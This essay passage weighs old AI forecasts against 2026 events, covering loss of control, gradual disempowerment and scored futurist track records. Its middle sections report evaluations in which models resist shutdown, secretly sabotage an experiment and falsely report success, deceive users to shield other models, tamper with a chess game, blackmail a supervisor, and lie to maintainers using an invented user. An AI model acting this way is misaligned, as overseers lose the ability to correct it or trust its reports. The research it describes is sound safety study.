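METR's investigators have tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, which nobody could measure until recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that they found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

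That gives Yudkowsky some support, since a loop of the kind he described seems to be starting inside a single company. But the evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers, a reason that supports Hanson's view. If improvements were useful only to the system that produced them, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, the company would have had little to hide. Secrecy could still keep improvements local for a while, but so far it hasn't put anyone far ahead. OpenAI announced the weaker Riemann result in October, and Anthropic's model helped prove the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

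Informed people still disagree about when AI will match or surpass human experts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

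They disagree less than the ten-year gap suggests, since an AI could equal the best experts years before machines take over every job, including the physical ones. The main uncertainty is how well progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields. Mathematics may be an exception, because a proof is about the easiest kind of achievement for a machine to check. If Patel is right, Vinge's deadline will look remarkably accurate for a guess made in 1993. If Erdil's median is right, Vinge was about ten years too early and Moravec, who said 2040, was almost exactly right.

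## Loss of control

Knowing when superhuman machines would arrive would not settle whether people could control them. Writers of the period described two very different ways people might lose control. Omohundro and Yudkowsky developed the account in which machines take control because it helps them achieve their goals. In Kaczynski's account, people hand control to machines because machines make better decisions.

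The two accounts differ most on what happens when somebody wants to stop a machine. In Omohundro's account, the machine will resist the order, while in Kaczynski's, nobody will dare to give it, though the machine might well obey.

The first account predicts that machines will defy people and hide what they are doing, which even a single machine that nobody depends on could do. Kaczynski's account predicts that people will grow more dependent on machines, which could happen even if the machines always obeyed. Making machines more obedient would reduce the first danger but could worsen the second, because people would trust obedient machines with more decisions.

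### Orders to shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues' test of the first forecast, the most thorough so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

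When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The test's standard was stricter, since anything except immediate compliance counted as a failure.

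| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than finishing the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down once the task is finished | 100% |

The DeepMind team concluded that the model had been unsure which of two orders mattered more, and that the test was poor evidence of a drive to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct either, and resists shutdown only because it could not play chess if turned off. A model that resists while it has a task and complies once the task is done behaves much as his argument predicts. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) also attributes such results to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct.

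Below the DeepMind post, one commenter made a similar point and added that the models gave more weight to following clear instructions. Another replied that protecting one task is much weaker than a general habit of self-preservation, which the test did not show.

That seems right, and it affects how worried we should be. Omohundro allowed that designers could counteract such drives, and in DeepMind's test a few clear sentences were enough to do so. Thorstad adds that the math problems involved no serious harm, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from a single model. He also finds a gap in the general argument, because a machine may have several goals at once, and staying switched on could work against one of them, such as respecting what people want.

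### Sabotage and cheating

Models sometimes override people for reasons that have little to do with their own survival. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models through a scenario in a simulated AI company, 20 times each. The model played a research agent that had objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project's leader had overruled the objection, and the experiment was about to run.

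Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it made sure the experiment would have no effect and then reported success, admitting what it had done only when the leader asked directly. The other eleven models interfered secretly once in total, but each openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

Models may also protect each other. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model being shut down. All seven acted to preserve the other model, in some cases by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown. Omohundro's account does not easily explain this, since a chess robot gains nothing by rescuing another robot. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying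 how people protect each other, which is common in human writing.

Cheating fits Omohundro's account better. When researchers told models to play chess against a much stronger program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek's R1 cheated in 8%. Unlike Omohundro's robot, whose goal was to play good chess, these models apparently aimed only to win.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The paper also describes another training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them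 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model can evidently learn to leave things out without anybody intending it, which is why Google avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

### Are the tests too artificial?

In a 2025 experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The experiment's designers admitted that their story had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

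*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses this case in a broader criticism of the field. It compares tests for scheming in AI to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers mistook random signing for sentences. It criticizes the newer research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory and exaggerating its results. It also points out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver between the two. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity, though it is formally the same as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down.

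The wording of a test can also greatly affect the results. According to a comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage in those tests. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated company, though it secretly sabotaged the experiment at about the same rate in the other runs. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for bad behavior and adjusted their scenarios to produce it, so their figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

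These are good reasons to doubt the rates and any claim about what a model "wants". They are weaker reasons to dismiss the risk of harm, since a real user can easily give an agent conflicting orders. Some bad behavior has also happened outside staged scenes. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming project, to make him change his mind. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went through 180,000 transcripts of people using AI and found 698 cases of deception, covert action or failure to follow the user's intentions, according to Rogelberg. That is about four in a thousand, and the category is broad.

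The OpenAI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 also gained access they should not have had, as one would expect from Omohundro's point about resources. But they mostly used it to finish particular tasks or to find out how those tasks were graded. None of this amounts to an attempt to take control of society.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano thinks such an attempt could come soon. He helped invent the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the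 US military.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, give most of the reasoning:

1. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from wanting to help people.
2. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading.
3. Better graders, and fixes for each kind of cheating, will help for the next few generations of models.
4. No single method now available has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.
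5. Unless development slows down, there is about a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

His example of the second step was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the people maintaining the code got in its way, it lied to them and invented another user to support its request.

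Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's shorter-term estimate. If that 10% assumes the same pace of development as his one-in-three chance that a machine able to take over will be built, his estimates imply that such a machine would take over within the year in roughly three cases out of ten, so even he doesn't treat takeover as the automatic result of building one.

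The evidence for the first two steps is strong, and it improves on Omohundro's argument by explaining how real training could produce a machine with bad aims. The later steps rest on Christiano's judgment. He knows the field unusually well, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to check his judgment against.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most developed modern case for the second forecast. No machine in it needs to disobey anyone:

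1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
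4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and some may be unable to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, people would earn less and have less influence as customers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive these changes, since a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not.

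This fixes the weakest part of Kaczynski's argument, the step from dependence to obedience. On this account, people lose the power to overrule machines because nobody needs their labor, taxes or spending. It also makes the obvious remedy, having the government share out the wealth from AI, less attractive, because people would have an income but would depend on the government's goodwill.

Oil states are an imperfect precedent. Many governments that depend on oil revenue give their citizens little say, but Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country's institutions may therefore matter more than where its revenue comes from. The argument also assumes that AI keeps advancing while people lose power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several gradual scenarios. Serious social disorder could interrupt the supply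 of chips and electricity long before the sixth step.

### How much people rely on machine decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Severe cases included Claude writing whole personal messages that users apparently sent word for word, and giving definite moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user, but the rate rose over time and was much higher for subjects such as relationships.

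Users rated these conversations higher than others. This partly fits the drift argument, because people are choosing to rely on the machine. But Kaczynski thought they would do so because machines made better decisions, and a high rating shows only that the user was pleased. In some of the worst conversations, the machine encouraged people who believed that others were persecuting them. This is closer to Lanier's view that people can talk themselves into deferring to a machine.

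Companies have handed more over to AI than individuals have, at least in software. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly.

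Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Nobody seems to publish reliable figures for either. Their third step also requires AI to replace human work on a large scale, and employment figures don't yet show that.

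### Should people ever hand over decisions?

Kaczynski did not expect people to give up power on purpose, but some now discuss it openly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should stay in charge.

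Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it was often desirable to let AI drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself. He also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

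The denial is clear, and some employees' views are not company policy. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. But a person can want AI to make some life-critical decisions, such as when to brake a car, without wanting it to rule.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is sensible, but the drift argument is that such distinctions gradually break down. A program that checks benefit claims is doing a task, but it is also doing some of the governing if it decides who counts as disabled and no official has time to review its answers. The rival executives' support for human control doesn't answer the drift argument either, because their companies also sell software that makes decisions for people.

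### Can people still stop the machines?

So far, developers can stop their AI systems, at least when they notice a problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

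These pauses count against the strongest version of both forecasts, because the models did not prevent them and the company survived. They also weaken Vinge's claim that competition makes stopping impossible, though two short pauses by one company fall far short of an agreement among rivals.

The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, which may come long after the problem starts. In July, OpenAI's agents had used their new message board for eleven days before a security alert exposed them, so a faster switch would have made little difference without better monitoring. The pauses are also a weak test of dependence, because OpenAI only stopped developing new models. This inconvenienced its researchers, but customers could keep using the old models. Switching off a system that hospitals or banks relied on every day would be a much harder test.

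People have taken decisions back from simpler software. Australia abandoned Robodebt only after about four years. That case suggests reversal is possible but slow.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that institutions in general are slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense.

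Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think institutions will limit how fast AI changes society. This answers the forecast of a sudden takeover better than the forecast of gradual drift. A machine that needs permits, customers and human cooperation can't easily take over in a week, but drift was always expected to be slow. Kulveit and colleagues worry about where competition will push institutions. Both views could be right, in which case people would have more time to act but would still need to act.

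### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Mechanism | Actor | Harm | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take control to serve their goals (Omohundro, Yudkowsky) | Materialized in part | Materialized in part | Pending | None given |
| People hand over control because machines decide better (Kaczynski) | Materialized in part | Materialized | Pending | None given |

AI models sometimes resist shutdown, seek access and hide what they have done, but clear instructions usually stop the resistance, and the models' aims have mostly been narrow. People and companies voluntarily hand decisions to machines, though not always because the machines' decisions are better, and they can still take back control of most of those decisions.

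The first forecast would come true if an AI system kept running and gaining resources against a clear order from the people responsible for it, and they could not stop it. A system that escaped for a few days before someone shut it down would be a serious warning but would not fulfill the forecast. The forecast would look much weaker if machines clearly better than human experts worked for years with wide access to money and computers, and still accepted correction when they had a good chance of avoiding it. Christiano's version is easier to check because his three years end in November 2029. But he gave a takeover roughly even odds only if development continues at full speed, so if governments slowed development and no takeover happened by then, that would not prove him wrong.

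The second forecast would come true if a government or several large institutions wanted to overrule the machines they used, had the legal power to do so, and found that they couldn't without wrecking services people need to live. Regular drills could provide evidence against it. If a hospital system or tax office can switch off its AI for a week and still do its job, its staff have kept the ability to decide for themselves.

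## Scored track records

Nobody can grade the forecasts about losing control of machines yet, but enough time has passed to check many of the period's smaller predictions. Several people have gone through long lists of them and counted how many were right and wrong. They have tested Kurzweil's most often, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made so many predictions for 2009 and 2019.

### Two tests of Kurzweil

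Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the two largest independent tests. For the first, he split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged as many as they had time for, in random order. A statement counted as correct if it had come true by 2011, two years after the predicted date. For the second, in 2020, Armstrong split the predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. Of the 34 volunteers, 24 judged every statement.

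| Judgment | About 2009 (531 judgments) | About 2019 (3,078 judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | About half |

Kurzweil was right a little under half the time about 2009 and about a quarter of the time about 2019. Some of the drop may come from stricter scoring, because the volunteers who judged the 2019 predictions allowed no leeway. They agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, and marked all five false. These concerned virtual reality or artificial touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images.

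Armstrong and colleagues called the first result impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. One was that people would link idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers. But a separate group of volunteers, working under looser conditions, judged the 2009 statements more harshly. According to *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), 30% of that group's judgments were at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false.

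### How the same forecaster scores 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's own count was much higher. In early 2010 he said that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 (94%) were correct or nearly so. By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book. He marked 115 of these correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a year or two. He was still quoting the combined figure of 86% when Fortune (2017) interviewed him. Asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

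In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7% correct. He used Wikipedia's list of the predictions, which one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as support for the 86% figure. The list drew on more than one book and included predictions for 2019 as well as 2009. Luu found 59 that he could judge and marked four of them right. When he added some borderline cases, the score rose to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

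The two men were therefore grading different lists, but they also read the predictions very differently. One item on Luu's list said that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that imitate natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the item wrong because it required both to be. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this prediction essentially correct after getting close to a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk and pointing out that some chips contain several processors.

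In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie complained that Kurzweil kept combining correct statements with doubtful ones, and thought that generous readings could leave a prediction with almost no content. For example, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he only meant that people would carry small computers, many of his listeners were already doing so.

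Simple arithmetic shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a forecaster makes five claims about a future gadget, each with an independent 70% chance of being right.

- **Strict grader.** The whole prediction counts only if all five parts are right. The chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%.
- **Splitter.** Each part counts as a separate prediction, so the expected score is 70%.
- **Charitable grader.** The prediction counts if at least three of the five parts are right. The chance is about 84%.

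The forecaster knows the same amount about the future in all three cases, but the scores differ by nearly as much as Luu's and Kurzweil's.

Real predictions are seldom independent. If the five parts depended on one invention, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the three scores would be closer. Splitting a prediction can also turn a qualification into an extra point. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, although the second half required almost no foresight.

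The results also depend on how the marks are combined. The 12% in the table is a share of individual judgments. Luu instead averaged the marks for each statement, and only three of the 105 statements about 2019 came out as plainly true. Averaging pulls both extremes toward the middle. If four volunteers mark a statement true (1) and one marks it false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". By the same method, only 32 statements (30%) came out as plainly false, although about half of the individual judgments were "false".

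The volunteers' scores are the most useful of these because their reputations didn't depend on the result. However, most of the volunteers came from one online community, not a cross-section of experts, and Luu doubted that its members' votes were reliable. Still, people who grade themselves have an obvious reason to be lenient. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines gives a self-graded score of 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct" for another set of 1990s forecasts, which is almost the same as Kurzweil's.

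### Should a late prediction count?

Some of the statements about 2019 look much better now. The table takes five that the volunteers or Luu had marked wrong.

| Prediction for 2019 | True in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| People deal with computers mainly by speech and gesture, and keyboards are rare | Partly. Computers hold fluent spoken conversations, but people still mostly type and tap |
| People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities | Yes. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion |
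| Most business transactions involve a simulated person | Partly. Chatbots answer many customers' questions, but most purchases need no conversation |
| Virtual artists emerge in all the arts | Largely. Programs make pictures, songs and films, though many people don't take them seriously as artists |
| Computers do most of the driving | No. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people still do nearly all the driving |

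The prediction about relationships may have come true on time. Kurzweil said only that such relationships would be beginning, and by 2019 Microsoft was reporting hundreds of millions of users for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had warned that volunteers might mark a prediction false simply because they hadn't heard of the newest products.

Kurzweil thinks a near miss on the date should count as a hit. If a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033, he argues, he will lose his 2029 bet with Kapor but his vision will still be essentially correct, since his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. He has a point, because someone who predicted 2029 would have understood the technology much better than someone who predicted 2200.

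Ray Kurzweil has said he began putting dates on his predictions because inventions usually fail through bad timing. An inventor who launched a speech translator ten years too early would have gone bankrupt even though the idea was right. In 1999 Kurzweil expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM's machine of that speed arrived in 2012. That error is small on a historical scale, but a company that had relied on his date would have had to pay its staff for three more years.

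The fairest approach is to grade what happened separately from when it happened. A late prediction then counts as partly materialized, and the grader records the delay. Graders also need to set the grace period in advance. Many of Kurzweil's statements will stay true once they become true, so if any delay is acceptable, his score will almost inevitably rise over time. Armstrong's two-year grace period for a ten-year forecast would be equivalent to four years for a twenty-year one, which gives a deadline of 2023. By then, the prediction about relationships was true, the one about artists was arguable, and the other three were still wrong.

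Readers of the 2020 results suggested a way to test whether Kurzweil's delays follow a pattern. If he is always about ten years early, most of his statements about 2019 should be true by 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, by 2039. The delays in the table are too uneven to show whether either pattern holds.

A predicted event can also happen late and for a different reason. Kurzweil expected remote teaching to be normal by 2019 because the software would be so good. Much teaching did move online in 2020, but because of a pandemic. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the volunteers to ignore this shift, which was sensible, since most schools went back to their classrooms.

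### Dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns because they could not count correct predictions. More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predicted dates was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

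Such a wide spread means large errors whatever happens, because a group's typical error (its root-mean-square error) can't be smaller than the standard deviation of its predictions. Even if the experts' average date is exactly right, their typical error will be about 26 years.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the poor performance partly to a lack of feedback. Experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years does not. Armstrong and colleagues add that hard work on a known method is fairly easy to schedule, but a new insight is not. Their example of an insight nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, twelve years after the paper appeared.

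Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sorted 65 forecasts by individuals and found that three groups had produced about 70% of them. One was a circle of 1990s futurists who mostly knew each other from the same mailing lists, and another was people whom one transhumanist had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that paid for the search had close ties to the mailing lists, so it may have found its own acquaintances most easily. The 95 dates are therefore better evidence about these circles than about AI researchers in general.

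Muehlhauser also checked the common belief that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a few years. Optimism was high from 1956 to about 1973. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. But some famous examples are misleading. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs because they would still be relatively better at them. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

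In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought they would take more than fifty, or until after 2022. Muehlhauser found that after 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collection contained only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The failures of the 1960s are therefore a weak reason to dismiss Vinge or Moravec, who based their dates on computing power rather than the promise of a particular program.

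### Are futurists any good?

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to people who thought the long-run future was too hard to predict. He asked a research firm, Arb Research, to score predictions about technology and its effects in the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers. He chose writers who were famous for their stories to avoid selecting forecasters who were famous for being right. He used the predictions about events at least thirty years ahead.

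| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Rate if the third group counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive because many of his predictions were far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens. Heinlein did badly, getting one right of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could settle. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". He concluded that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously even if they were only as good as these casual guesses.

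Luu objected that Karnofsky kept rounding in the futurists' favor. He argued that near misses should count as misses and that leaving them out raises the score, as the last two columns show. The last column is slightly too harsh, because some of the predictions it counts as misses were unclear rather than wrong. Luu also found that Arb had marked as correct some statements that he would not have called predictions, such as one about what "may well" happen.

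Luu's more important objection was to the comparison with AI forecasts. Karnofsky trusted the AI forecasts more because researchers had spent thousands of hours on them and stated their probabilities. Luu replied that one influential forecast depended heavily on a guess about how far the price of computing would fall. Changing that guess alone moved the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 34% to 88%, so careful work on the rest of the model couldn't make the forecast more reliable than the guess.

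Luu is right about the scoring. Karnofsky's conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since even 35% would be a useful success rate for surprising predictions made decades ahead. But nobody has a good baseline. A coin toss is the wrong one, because most detailed statements about the future are false. A better baseline would be how likely well-informed people at the time thought each statement was, but it is too late to ask them about predictions from the 1960s.

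Without a baseline for comparison, a high score may only reflect cautious predictions. When Luu checked, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were also fairly safe, such as that the world economy would keep growing.

Karnofsky notes that other studies have produced overall rates as far apart as 37% and 76%. These are hard to interpret for the same reason. Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues tested which features of a technology forecast were associated with accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon clearly mattered. Forecasts that extended measured trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were good at predicting whether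 something would happen but less good at predicting when, which is another reason to score the two separately. Forecasters were as likely to put a technology's arrival too late as too early.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. They found the forecasts quite accurate overall, and much better on gathering and processing information than on weapons' physical effects. Kurzweil similarly did better on software than on medicine, where he expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the actual American figure as 78.9 years.

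### Scoring worries

Most scored predictions describe products or hopes, not dangers. In his review of the 2009 predictions, Kurzweil spends 23 pages on computers and seven on politics and society. His prediction about privacy is one of the few worries on the 2019 list. A good record on laptops is weak evidence that the same person understands how a police force will use them.

Even the predictions about weapons mostly leave out the harm. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "unmanned intelligent airborne devices" would dominate warfare, and he marked this correct because of American drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. That was generous, since people flew those drones by remote control. The war in Ukraine fits the prediction much better. But the prediction doesn't cover who would choose the targets or who would die by mistake, which is what worried Sparrow and Sharkey.

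Nobody has scored the techno-critics or activists in this way, largely because they gave few dates. The closest thing to a scored argument about danger is the blogger 1a3orn's comparison of Yudkowsky and Hanson, which mostly covers how AI would develop rather than what harm it would do.

Hit rates also penalize accurate warnings about unlikely events. Suppose a writer warns of ten unrelated disasters and correctly gives each a 10% chance. On average one will happen, so the writer will score 10% and look unreliable. There is also a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none will happen, which would make the score zero. Yet all ten probabilities were correct, and some of the warnings may have been well worth acting on. Grading such a writer fairly would require a long list of warnings with a probability for each, and hardly anyone in the 1990s or 2000s recorded their worries that way.

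## What the accurate essays have in common

The table below compares seven claims that came true at least in part with seven that failed, to look for reasons why some writers were right and others were wrong. It includes the failures because a trait that all the accurate essays share doesn't explain their accuracy if the failed essays share it too. It leaves out pending claims, such as Omohundro's and Kaczynski's.

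For each claim, the table shows whether the technology it relied on already worked when the author wrote, and whether the author knew that technology at first hand. It also shows whether the claim rested on what organizations stood to gain or on a technical breakthrough, how many separate things had to happen for it to come true, and whether it included a date.

| Claim | Verdict | Already working? | Rests on | First-hand knowledge? | Things that must go right | Dated? |
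|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agre: employers reorganize work so that computers can record it | Materialized | Yes | Incentives | Yes | 2 | No |
| Kurzweil: databases hold practically every move people make | Materialized | Yes | Incentives | No | 1 | Yes |
| Moravec: cheap computers match the brain's raw power | Materialized | Yes | Incentives | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Weld and Etzioni: software agents do damage by obeying orders | Materialized | No | Breakthrough | Yes | 2 | No |
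| Sharkey: an arms race in military robots | Materialized | Yes | Incentives | Yes | 1 | No |
| Vinge: competition keeps AI advancing despite fear of it | Materialized in part | Yes | Incentives | No | 2 | No |
| Joy: self-copying programs disable computers and networks, but do nothing worse | Materialized in part | Yes | Neither | Yes | 1 | No |
| Joy: a breakthrough to molecular assemblers | Did not materialize | No | Breakthrough | No | 4 | Yes |
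| Vinge: enhancing people is easier than building AI | Did not materialize | Yes | Breakthrough | No | 3 | No |
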